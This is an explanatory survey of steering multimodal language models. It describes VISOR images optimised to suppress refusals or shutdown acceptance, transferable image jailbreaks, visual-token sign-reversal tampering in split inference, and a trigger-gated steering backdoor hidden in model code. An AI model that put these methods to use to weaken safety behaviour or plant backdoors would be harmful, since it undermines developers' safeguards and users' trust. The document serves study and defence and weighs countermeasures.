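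Another experiment tested whether adding a vector could replace gendered words such as "man" with neutral ones such as "person". Using the same vector for all pictures changed 232 of 794 gendered captions in LLaVA-1.5. Using a separate vector for each group of gendered representations, directed towards the nearest neutral group, changed 632. In Qwen2-VL, the two methods changed 134 and 300 of 926 captions.

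### When the right change depends on the picture

Choosing among a few vectors helps, but some tasks need a different change for almost every input. In a safety example from *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025), a model should refuse to help with a crime, but the right response to a medical question may be to recommend a doctor, so an average of the two changes may suit neither request.

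Questions about whether an object is in a picture show the problem more starkly. Parekh and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 on each question twice, once with the correct answer attached and once with the wrong one, and subtracted the representations of the last token at layer 14:

z = h(question with correct answer) − h(question with wrong answer)

Suppose the first entry of a vector is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". A question about a dog that is in the picture might give z = (2, 1), and a question about a chair that isn't there might give z = (−2, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), so the part that separates right answers from wrong ones has cancelled out.

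Parekh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the many different objects in the questions make the vectors too varied for an average to be useful. In either case, a developer can't compute z for a new question without already knowing the answer. They therefore trained a small network g to predict it. The network has two layers with 100 units between them, and its input is the representation h of the prompt's last token, from before the model has generated anything. Training minimises the squared error

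‖z − g(h)‖²

At inference, the method adds αg(h) to the representation of every generated token at layer 14. Training g needs only saved vectors, so the LMM doesn't have to run again. Like MRT's editor, g computes a different change for each input. However, g learns to reproduce existing steering vectors, while MRT's editor learns from the model's final answers.

The test set was POPE, in which half of the questions ask about an object that isn't in the picture. That absent object is chosen at random, because it is common, or because it often appears alongside things that are in the picture (the "adversarial" version). The table gives accuracy in percent.

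| Absent objects | No steering | Random vector | Average vector | Predicted vector | Vector computed from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The average vector made the model slightly worse in all three versions, and in two of them it did no better than a random vector of comparable length. The predicted vector helped in all three, but the gains are modest. If the test used a fifth of each version's 3,000 questions, the gain on the adversarial version is about 13 questions out of 600.

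The network also learned from POPE's answers, since 70% of the data was used to train it. Predicting z requires information about whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", so g may work partly as a classifier trained for this test. Fine-tuning on the same questions would be a useful comparison. Free descriptions of 500 pictures are a more independent check, and they improved only slightly. Two standard measures of invented objects fell from 52.8% to 51.8% and from 17.3% to 16.1%. A judge model preferred the steered description 64% of the time.

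In their safety experiment, Parekh and colleagues also scored answer quality from 0 to 9. It fell from 6.92 to 6.56 with predicted vectors and to 6.36 with random ones. The random vectors still lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.276 to 0.183. Simply disturbing the model therefore achieves a good part of the reduction seen with predicted vectors, so the whole reduction can't be credited to steering towards safety.

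### Steering pictures with vectors made from text

Writing two sentences that differ in one respect is much easier than finding two such photographs. In adapter-based models, a vector computed from sentences might also work on visual tokens. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a patch of yellow-orange in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took a direction for "red" from the text-only Gemma-2-9B and added it to the visual tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, which is built on the same language model. At a strength of 25 the model still reported yellow-orange, at 50 orange, and at 75 red.

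They then used text vectors to make models more accurate. For counting, they wrote 20 sentences such as "There are three apples", averaged the representations of the number words, and subtracted the average for the other words. At most, the resulting vector makes number-related information more prominent, without favouring any particular number.

The largest gain was on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, where Idefics3-8B's accuracy at counting the objects rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. The widely quoted 34.2% gain is therefore in percentage points, and the relative improvement is 57%. The best result on spatial questions was a 15.8% gain, probably also in points, on What'sUp-A, a set of 408 pictures of household objects. Across all the new datasets, vectors made this way gave an average gain of 7.6%, compared with 1.0% for the best of 30 written instructions.

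Gan and colleagues used several hundred labelled questions from another dataset to choose the layer and the strength, and up to 50 questions from each new dataset to choose which tokens to edit. They suspect that Idefics3 could already count but didn't fully use this ability on pictures. That seems plausible, since 20 sentences are unlikely to have taught it to count. Running the same search with a random vector would show how much of the gain comes from the search itself.

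*Line of Sight* found that text-derived vectors for ImageNet classes steered LLaVA-NeXT no better than random ones. Those vectors came from the class names alone, either from the output layer's vectors for those words or from running the names through the model. Xing and colleagues instead made text vectors by averaging over whole stories about an emotion, and these worked on visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL, adding them raised the emotion's log-probability by 4.77 on AffectNet, almost as much as adding image-derived vectors did. Text that supplies some context may therefore give better vectors than a bare name, although the two studies also used different models and concepts.

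The text and image vectors for an emotion had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 in this comparison, so a text vector's component along the image vector is only a quarter of the text vector's length. The image vector at a fifth of its usual strength raised the log-probability by only 1.66. The overlap alone therefore probably can't explain the text vector's effect of 4.77, and the rest of the text vector must contribute as well.

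Zeng and colleagues studied transfer in both directions in models that generate images. They divided the success of a transferred vector by the success of one made in the same medium as the output, so a ratio of 1 means the two vectors worked equally well.

| Concept | Text vector steering images | Image vector steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
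| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

An average above 1 can reflect weak image-derived vectors rather than unusually good text vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the image-derived vectors steered images poorly, so they were easy to match. The failure of "left or right" is compatible with the spatial gains of Gan and colleagues, because a general vector for spatial relations doesn't have to distinguish left from right.

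A direction can transfer between text and pictures even when a model represents the two far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy picture is more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. As a simplified example, if happy and sad pictures are at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and happy and sad sentences are at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), then pictures and sentences are 20 units apart, but the step from sad to happy is (0, 2) in both. Real vectors match less closely. In UniAR, the cosine similarity between text and image vectors was between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the eight concepts and around zero for the other three.

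Some transferred vectors had effects nobody had specified. A vector for formal language, made only from sentences, gave people in UniAR's images more formal clothes. A vector for low image resolution made the model's text shorter and less certain.

Vectors taken from one model can also work in another. Xing and colleagues added InternVL3.5's image vectors without any conversion to Qwen3-VL, which has a closely related language model, and the vectors worked almost as well as Qwen3-VL's own (+4.83 against +4.96). Vectors from Ministral-3 had almost no effect (+0.04) until the researchers aligned the two models' representations using 3,000 ordinary photographs, which raised the effect to +3.33. Someone can therefore prepare a working vector on a related open model, but to get its effect they still need either control of the running model or an image that produces a similar shift.

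## An image that reproduces an internal edit

*VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) adjusts the pixels of an image until the image shifts a model's representations much as a steering vector would. The result is an ordinary image file, so a person can upload it without any control over the running model. These images change how the model behaves, such as how readily it refuses requests, rather than what it reports seeing.

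### Matching the vector from outside

Phute and Balakrishnan start with a steering vector v, computed as a difference of means, and a neutral grey image x₀. They record the representations of certain text tokens when the model receives the grey image, and add the vector to get a set of targets. They then search for an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ λ ‖h(x, p) − [h(x₀, p) + αv]‖²

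Here h(x, p) is the representation of a text token when the model receives image x and prompt p, and α is the steering strength. The sum covers many prompts and one or more layers, and λ sets the weight of each layer. The goal is to find a single image that brings the text tokens' representations close to where the steering vector would have put them, whatever the prompt.

Suppose the grey image gives h = (1, 2) and αv is (3, 1), so the target is h + αv = (4, 3). The grey image's squared distance from the target is 3² + 1² = 10. An image that gives h = (3, 3) has a squared distance of 1, so it reproduces most of the edit.

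The same pixels have to work for every prompt, however, and there may be no image that reaches all the targets.

Preparing the image requires white-box access to the model, because the search has to trace how each pixel affects the representations, but anyone who can upload an image to the model can then use it. Phute and Balakrishnan argue that this makes steering practical for closed models that people reach over the internet. That is true for the model's developer, who has the weights, but an outsider has to prepare the image on other models and hope that it also works on the closed one.

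### What the images changed

The experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, two adapter-based models from 2023 and 2024, and three behaviours: refusing requests, accepting being shut down ("anti-survival"), and sycophancy. Each test question comes with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. If the model gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, the score for the question is

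100 × p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

The table shows average scores. In each pair, the first score comes from trying to strengthen the behaviour and the second from trying to weaken it. The written instructions are system prompts such as "You always refuse user requests and never reveal information."

| Behaviour and model | No steering | Written instruction | Steering vector | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 82.4 / 69.8 | 93.4 / 33.4 | 83.1 / 41.7 |
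| Refusal, Idefics2 | 52.0 | 83.2 / 56.5 | 81.7 / 30.0 | 94.0 / 23.1 |
| Anti-survival, LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 60.8 / 49.8 | 61.2 / 41.0 | 60.2 / 37.2 |
| Anti-survival, Idefics2 | 45.6 | 64.8 / 41.6 | 62.5 / 31.3 | 67.5 / 34.4 |
| Sycophancy, LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 67.9 / 67.4 | 72.6 / 39.4 | 69.8 / 39.3 |
| Sycophancy, Idefics2 | 75.5 | 74.4 / 75.9 | 75.6 / 36.7 | 75.6 / 39.4 |

For refusal in LLaVA-1.5, the image produces about two-thirds of the vector's upward shift and three-quarters of its downward shift. In Idefics2, the image has a larger effect than the vector in both directions. An image that only imitated the vector shouldn't have a larger effect than the vector, so the image probably also changes something the formula doesn't measure, such as representations at other layers or tokens.

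The images raise sycophancy by less than one point in either model. Phute and Balakrishnan attribute this to the high scores before steering, but LLaVA-1.5's refusal score started almost as high and rose by 19 points. A simpler explanation is that the vectors barely raised sycophancy, so the images had little effect to reproduce. Both methods lowered sycophancy by about 30 points or more, though the test has only 50 questions.

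In LLaVA-1.5, written instructions strengthen refusal and anti-survival behaviour about as well as the images do. The images' clearest advantage is in weakening behaviours. The instruction meant to make the model refuse less raised its refusal score from 64.3 to 69.8. But the comparison uses only one instruction for each direction, and better wording might have worked.

The score also depends only on the probabilities of the two supplied answers. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the score is 75, although the model would produce something else 96% of the time. A fall in the refusal score from 64.3 to 41.7 therefore doesn't show how many more requests the model would fulfil when writing freely, or how useful its answers would be.

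Phute and Balakrishnan tested for side effects with MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. The images therefore leave the models' general knowledge intact, but MMLU's questions don't involve pictures, so the test can't show whether a steered model would still describe a user's photograph correctly.

### One image for several models

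In *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) searched for a single image that would steer both LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2. The models have different vision encoders and language models, and they turn an image into 576 and 64 visual tokens respectively. The researchers let every pixel take any value, so the result is a purpose-made picture rather than a photograph with a hidden change.

For refusal and anti-survival, the shared image worked nearly as well as separate images. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's refusal score to 35.3 and Idefics2's to 29.0. It was much worse at reducing sycophancy, lowering LLaVA-1.5's score only to 62.3, compared with 39.3 for a separate image. Balakrishnan and Phute report that the search for the shared image had not fully converged.

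They then tested the shared images on seven models not used in the search. The table shows how many points each behaviour's score changed with images meant to weaken it, compared with a random image.

| Unseen model | Refusal | Anti-survival | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | −4.8 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | −2.7 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.7 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
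| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.7 | −7.6 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4V | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

Most of the changes are in the intended direction but small. The last three models are closed, so their score is the share of questions on which they showed the behaviour. GPT-4V's three-point fall in sycophancy amounts to one or two questions out of 50. Images meant to strengthen a behaviour transferred only to the two GPT-4 models. Balakrishnan and Phute call the transfer weak, but warn that a sufficiently general image could suppress refusals across models.

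This agrees with an earlier, much larger study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, worked with more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the models used to make them, even when one image had to work on eight models at once. The images had little or no effect on other models, including some with the same vision encoder or language model.

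Transfer improved only between near-identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one trained on additional data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. Making the image with eight models closely related to the target brought the target's score close to 87.5%. But the attack did not transfer to a model whose projector had been through a separate first stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable attacks does not show that none exist.

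*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that two networks can give the same output for every input and still arrange their internal vectors differently. Suppose one network has a two-entry internal vector and outputs the first entry, while another stores the same entries in reverse order and outputs the second. Adding (1, 0) to each vector raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. If the two arrangements differ by a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the effect of such an edit on the second network averages about 1% of the size of its effect on the first, and is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one.

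This argument applies directly to steering vectors. Applying it to images requires a further assumption, because two networks that give the same output for every input must also respond identically to an altered image. Gupta and colleagues argue that the projector makes an image act like an internal edit. No two of the adapter-based models they compared had similar visual tokens after the projector. When they bypassed this difference by optimising the visual tokens directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer.

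In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that earlier image jailbreaks transferred poorly but report strong transfer with a new method.

Attacks that use altered pictures to mislead closed models have become more effective. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of pictures, altering one picture in each pair so that its internal representation resembled the other's. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

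These results are consistent with the weak transfer of VISOR++. Different vision encoders have all learned to recognise dogs, so an image can exploit features they share. How readily a model refuses depends much more on its language model and safety training. To change this, an image has to affect the right internal vectors through a projector that differs from model to model.

### Steering and disruption

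Making an LMM fail is easier than making it behave in a particular way. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed photographs so that the vision encoder's output pointed as far as possible from its original direction. Unlike VISOR, which has a specific target, this attack is untargeted, so any result sufficiently different from the original counts as a success.

It also requires less access. Mei and colleagues used only the encoder's weights, without the language model, the user's question or a correct answer. Many LMMs share a publicly available encoder, so an attacker could prepare such an image without access to the rest of the model.

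The tests used LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and OpenFlamingo-9B, and changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The average caption score on COCO, a standard photograph collection, fell from 104.8 to 5.8, a drop of 94.5%. Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, fell from 33.3% to 8.1%, a relative drop of 75.7%. The relative drop on VQAv2 was only 45.2%, perhaps because guessing is easier there.

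VISOR's MMLU results aren't enough to distinguish steering from this kind of disruption. An image that ruined the model's vision might also leave its MMLU score unchanged, since the questions don't require a picture. Stronger evidence is that separate VISOR images moved the same behavioural score in opposite directions, as intended, which general disruption would be unlikely to do.

### Defending the image and the encoder

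Since an altered image must pass through the vision encoder, one defence is to train the encoder on attacked images so that small pixel changes have less effect. FARE, an earlier such encoder, stays close to CLIP's original outputs so that developers can swap it into an existing LMM. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this compatibility limits the protection. They instead trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder already trained at very large scale on attacked images and their captions.

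The table compares results without an attack to results under a strong white-box attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The first two score columns are averages over two captioning tests, and the last two are averages over four question-answering tests.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
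| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with the LMM also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The robust encoder preserves far more of the model's ability under attack, though the model's scores still fall by half. Training the LMM on attacked images helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, this training lowered the caption score on clean images to 54.8 and gave no protection against the strong attack.

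A robust encoder can also help attackers. Mei and colleagues found that images made against FARE transferred better to other models than images made against ordinary CLIP. The FARE images lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 8.9, while the CLIP images lowered it only to 55.2. Mei and colleagues suggest that a robust encoder ignores superficial patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that other encoders also use.

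The other main defence cleans the image before the encoder receives it. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present DiffCAP, which adds random noise a little at a time until the encoder's output becomes stable. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, then restores a clean picture. They compared DiffCAP with FARE, DiffPure (an older diffusion method) and a trainable form of JPEG compression. These results are also for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with changes of up to 4 steps.

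| Defence | COCO captions, no attack | COCO captions, attacked | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| JPEG compression | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

DiffCAP almost eliminates the attack's effect on captions, but it lowers the TextVQA score by about nine points even on unattacked images, probably because cleaning blurs small text. The comparison also favours the cleaning methods, because the attacker knew the model but not that a cleaning step would follow, whereas an attack on a robust encoder targets the defence directly.

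Fu and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the attacker knew about DiffCAP and could make larger changes. LLaVA-1.5's caption score on COCO fell only from 122.2 to 114.9. This attack had to approximate how the cleaning step responds to each pixel, so a better approximation might do more damage. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to the image also helped ordinary LLaVA a great deal, even when the attacker expected noise. But they also found that the protection did not hold against attackers who could fully adapt to it.

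Cleaning the image is less effective against some attacks that aim for a particular wrong description. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), DiffPure reduced the average attack success rate from 43.25% to 25.83%, and JPEG compression to 29.39%.

None of these studies tests its defence on VISOR images, and good results against altered photographs may not carry over. Cleaning is meant to recover the original photograph, but a VISOR image made from grey noise has no useful original to recover. Robust encoders are trained to resist small changes, but VISOR++ does not limit how much the image changes. The closest evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, whose robust models produced much less toxic text when given jailbreak images with harmful prompts. A direct test would prepare new VISOR images against one of those models and measure how often the model refuses when it writes its own answers.

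## Tampering with visual tokens between a device and a server

In split inference, a phone or camera runs the vision encoder and the projector, then sends the visual tokens to a server that runs the much larger language model. Someone who controls this connection can write any numbers into the visual tokens, which someone who only alters the image cannot do.

In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed 10% of the visual tokens being sent to the server. When they reversed the sign of every number in those tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, fell from 88.39% to 0.23%. When they set the tokens to zero instead, accuracy was 88.31%.

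### What the attacker can reach

Split inference spares small devices from running a large language model. It also lets a system handle more requests, because devices and servers work in parallel, according to *Progressive Semantic Communication for Efficient Edge-Cloud Vision-Language Models* (2026). But the tokens are slow to send. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an average picture from one test became 1,225 tokens, or 4.8 megabytes, which Zhang and colleagues estimate would take 6.1 seconds to send over 4G and 1.7 seconds over 5G. Engineers therefore try to send less data. *LAST* (Yang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model on the device to pick the tokens most relevant to the question, and keeps 95.4% of the full accuracy with 12.5% of the tokens.

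Zhang and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attacker has no access to the model on either machine. The term describes only what the attacker knows, because the attacker can still change the projector's output, an intermediate layer, which would normally require white-box access to the running model. The attacker must keep the number of tokens and the length of each token the same, or the server will report an error.

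The attack is untargeted, whereas MRT's trained editors could be used to make the model give a chosen answer. An attacker who intercepts the connection might gain more control by running the same public encoder on another picture and sending those tokens instead, but the study doesn't test this.

### Four ways to change a token

The researchers picked the tokens at random and tried four edits. The table shows what each edit does to a token v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

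| Edit | Result | Length | Direction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Another token's vector | The other token's | The other token's | Depends on the other token |
| Zeroing | (0, 0) | 0 | None | 5 |
| Noise | (3, 4) + 5ε | Usually longer | Partly or wholly random | Depends on ε |
| Sign reversal | (−3, −4) | 5 | Opposite | 10 |

Here ε is a list of d random numbers, each typically about 1 in size, so its length is about √d. Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the token's length to keep the noise on the same scale as the token, but this makes the noise about √d times as long as the token. Judging by the file size for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each token has roughly 2,000 entries, so the noise would be about 45 times as long as the token. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the noise replaces the token's direction almost completely.

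The next table gives accuracy on MMBench with 10% of the tokens changed.

| Model | Untouched | Reordered | Zeroed | Noise | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 | 76.39 | 74.14 | 49.77 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 | 79.56 | 24.69 | 62.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 | 87.77 | 88.31 | 32.43 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 | 79.56 | 80.03 | 78.25 | 27.24 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 | 81.03 | 81.42 | 80.11 | 79.72 |
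| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 | 85.75 | 86.53 | 86.15 | 86.46 |

Reordering the tokens has little effect here, which agrees with earlier work on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled all of its visual tokens, and its scores on four tests fell by between 0.2 and 2.74 percentage points. One likely reason is that a token's vector contains information about where in the picture the token came from. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, trained a small network to recover the original positions of shuffled tokens from a vision transformer, and it was highly accurate at every layer.

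Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing which tokens to reverse. They roughly approximated attention using only the intercepted vectors, then searched for the tokens whose reversal would disturb it most. This took 36 milliseconds, a delay that would be hard to notice next to the transmission time. Choosing tokens this way usually helped the attack a little. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score to 30.5%, compared with 35.7% for random tokens. The largest gain was on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that includes visual illusions, where InternVL3.5-38B's score fell from 73.40% to 52.31%. On MMBench, however, the chosen tokens did no more damage to InternVL3.5-8B than random ones.

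### Missing tokens and misleading ones

Qwen2.5-VL-72B tolerates missing visual tokens far better than misleading ones. It still scored 80.65% on MMBench with 80% of its visual tokens set to zero, but reversing a tenth of the tokens ruined its score.

In sign reversal, the change in a token's direction probably matters more than the distance it moves, because language models usually rescale each vector to a standard length before using it, as Zhang and colleagues point out when discussing how to select tokens. The paper attributes the damage partly to this distance, which is twice the token's length. But by the paper's formula, the noise moves a token much further, and it does less harm to all three Qwen models.

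Attention may explain why reversing a token is so much worse than zeroing it. A layer gives each token a score s and then a weight proportional to eˢ. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 2 and −4. The third gets about 0.1% of the attention. Reversing its sign also reverses its score in the first layer, leaving aside any constants the model adds. Its score becomes 4, and it gets 79% of the attention. If the token is zeroed instead, its score is 0 and it gets 6% of the attention, but it contains nothing to pass on. The study doesn't measure attention inside the models, so this is a hypothesis.

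The rule also doesn't hold for every model. Zeroing 10% of the tokens cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MMBench score to 24.69%, while the noise left it at 62.46%. Zeroing the same share of tokens also cut the model's HallusionBench score from 65.19% to 29.34%, so the drop isn't limited to MMBench.

Unlike a deleted token, a zeroed token also keeps its place in the sequence, and few if any of the vectors in training would have looked like it. When Yang and colleagues deleted a random 87.5% of the tokens, an InternVL model's score on the Chinese version of MMBench fell only from 84.9% to 79.5%. Zeroing 80% of the tokens lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score on the English version from 83.20% to 69.42%. The models and questions differ, but deletion seems to do less harm. However, the same random deletion cut accuracy on questions about scanned documents, where details matter, from 89.7% to 21.6%.

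### The difference between the model families

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends strongly on a model's architecture and on how it combines images with text. They don't test which part of the design is responsible, and models within the same family responded differently. InternVL3.5-4B lost about two-thirds of its MMBench score to sign reversal, while larger models in its family barely changed. Larger Qwen models were no more robust than smaller ones. On OCRBench, reversal left the 3B model with 35.7%, the 7B model with 19.8% and the 72B model with 2.0%.

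InternVL3.5 was less robust than the Qwen models when the researchers reordered all the visual tokens. The three InternVL models' scores on OCRBench fell from over 80% to between 22.4% and 26.4%, while the Qwen models still scored between 70.2% and 78.7%. Perhaps this is because InternVL can divide a picture into tiles and encode each one separately. A token might then show its position within a tile but not which tile it came from, and losing that information would matter most for reading text.

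The larger InternVL models' resistance to sign reversal has limits too. InternVL3.5-38B scored 74.85% on MMBench with half its tokens reversed, 47.75% with 90% reversed, and 10.60% with all of them reversed.

### Wrong answers or unusable ones

A model that scores 0.23% on MMBench may just be guessing, even though guessing would normally score higher on multiple-choice questions. *MMBench* (2023) introduced a strict form of scoring in which the model answers each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and must get it right every time. Random guessing among four options then succeeds once in 4⁴ = 256 attempts, or 0.4% of the time, and a model that always answers "A" scores zero. Under this rule, GPT-4 scored 2.9% without the pictures.

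Zhang and colleagues ran their tests with VLMEvalKit (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit that offers strict scoring as an option. They don't say whether they used this option, but they appear to have, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the InternVL models scored between 13% and 19% with every visual token zeroed, when ordinary guessing should give about 25%.

HallusionBench gives better evidence that the outputs became unusable. Blind guessing gets about half of its 951 yes-or-no questions right (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*). With 10% of their tokens reversed, the 3B and 7B Qwen models got none right and the 72B model got one. The outputs very likely contained no readable answer, which *HallusionBench* (2023) counts as wrong when the question comes with a picture. A model that answered "yes" or "no" could score this low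 only by knowing the right answers and giving the opposite. With every token zeroed, the 72B model scored 46.37%, close to guessing, so it could evidently still produce readable answers without any picture.

An unreadable answer might be a refusal, an empty reply or nonsense. Degtiarev and colleagues found that removing the pictures from a different multiple-choice test raised the share of answers their software couldn't read from 10.3% to 67.5% for GPT-5-nano, but only from 0% to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Zhang and colleagues publish no example outputs, so we can't tell which kind of failure occurred in their tests. After sign reversal, their Qwen models scored 17% to 19% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, so either some answers were readable or the scoring software assigned an answer to unclear text.

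Nonsense or repeated refusals would soon alert users of such a service that something is wrong, while a fluent description of the wrong object might not. The paper says the edits disrupt the model's understanding of objects and their positions, but a collapse in accuracy alone doesn't show this.

### Protecting the connection

The study calls for defences but doesn't test any. The most direct defence is authenticated encryption, which is already standard for web traffic. Encryption hides the tokens from anyone on the connection. Authentication adds a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the server rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The server must also reject copies of earlier messages, since their codes would still be valid.

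Encryption without authentication doesn't reliably prevent tampering. Some ciphers let an attacker flip a bit of the message without reading it, and computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit, so an attacker could reverse the sign of a value in a visual token.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and replace the tokens undetected, so their attack applies only where this protection is absent or broken. That may be fairly common in small connected devices. Yousefi and Debroy (2026) write in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* that split systems often use unsecured wireless links. They also warn that some cryptographic methods are too demanding for small devices, but their examples are methods for computing on encrypted data, which are useful when the server itself is untrusted. Stopping an attacker on the connection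 requires only ordinary authenticated encryption, which is much less demanding.

An untrusted server is a separate risk because it has to decrypt the tokens to use them. Leggio and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the tokens that a vision transformer sends in split inference, even after the device had shuffled them. They reduced the leak by removing position information on the device and retraining the device's part of the model. Such a defence protects the user's privacy but does not stop anyone from altering the tokens later.

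The server could also check whether the tokens look normal. Their vector lengths would easily reveal zeroing, or noise as large as the published formula implies. A reversed token has a normal length, so the server would have to check its direction, for example by comparing it with the average direction of ordinary visual tokens. Reordering leaves each vector unchanged, so the server would have to compare each token's position with the position its contents suggest.

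Yousefi and Debroy's results show that a noisy connection can make such checks harder. They tested small image classifiers, not LMMs, using tampered data designed to resemble normal data. An existing detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of normal examples on a clean connection and 30.1% on a noisy one. Their own detector, which accounts for noise, scored up to 90% on a measure where chance is 50%, but it approached chance when the noise was strong. An authentication code avoids this problem if the system corrects transmission errors before checking the code.

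If a check fails, the server should request the tokens again. If there isn't time, leaving out the suspect tokens is probably safer than using them or replacing them with zeros, given how badly Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed with zeros.

Another option is to train the model to cope with damaged tokens. *Token Communication for Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ying, Qin and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent systems trained together with the language model to withstand a noisy channel. *Geometric Cross-Modal Token Selection for Latency-Constrained Multimodal Token Communication* (2026) instead chooses which tokens to send, assuming that some will be lost and arrive as zeros. Both approaches address accidental damage, but an attacker can choose a kind of damage that the designers didn't prepare for. Qwen2.5-VL-72B already copes well with zeros on MMBench, but this did not protect it against reversed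 signs.

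## A steering direction hidden in a shared model file

Encrypting the connection doesn't help if someone altered the model before the user downloaded it. A downloaded model consists of weights and the code for calculating with them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) showed that a small addition to this code can apply a steering vector whenever a chosen trigger appears in the user's question. In their tests, the addition made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse all harmless questions that contained the trigger, while the model's accuracy on other questions stayed the same.

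### A steering vector with a switch

The hidden edit has the form

h′ = h + sT(x)

Here h is a representation at one layer and s is a fixed steering vector. T(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so s takes effect only when the trigger is present.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays off until a trigger appears. This one is an architectural backdoor, because the trigger check is built into the model's structure rather than learned. The attacker needs white-box access to compute s, but not to apply the edit, because the victim runs the altered code. Once the victim is running that code, the attacker only needs someone to type the trigger.

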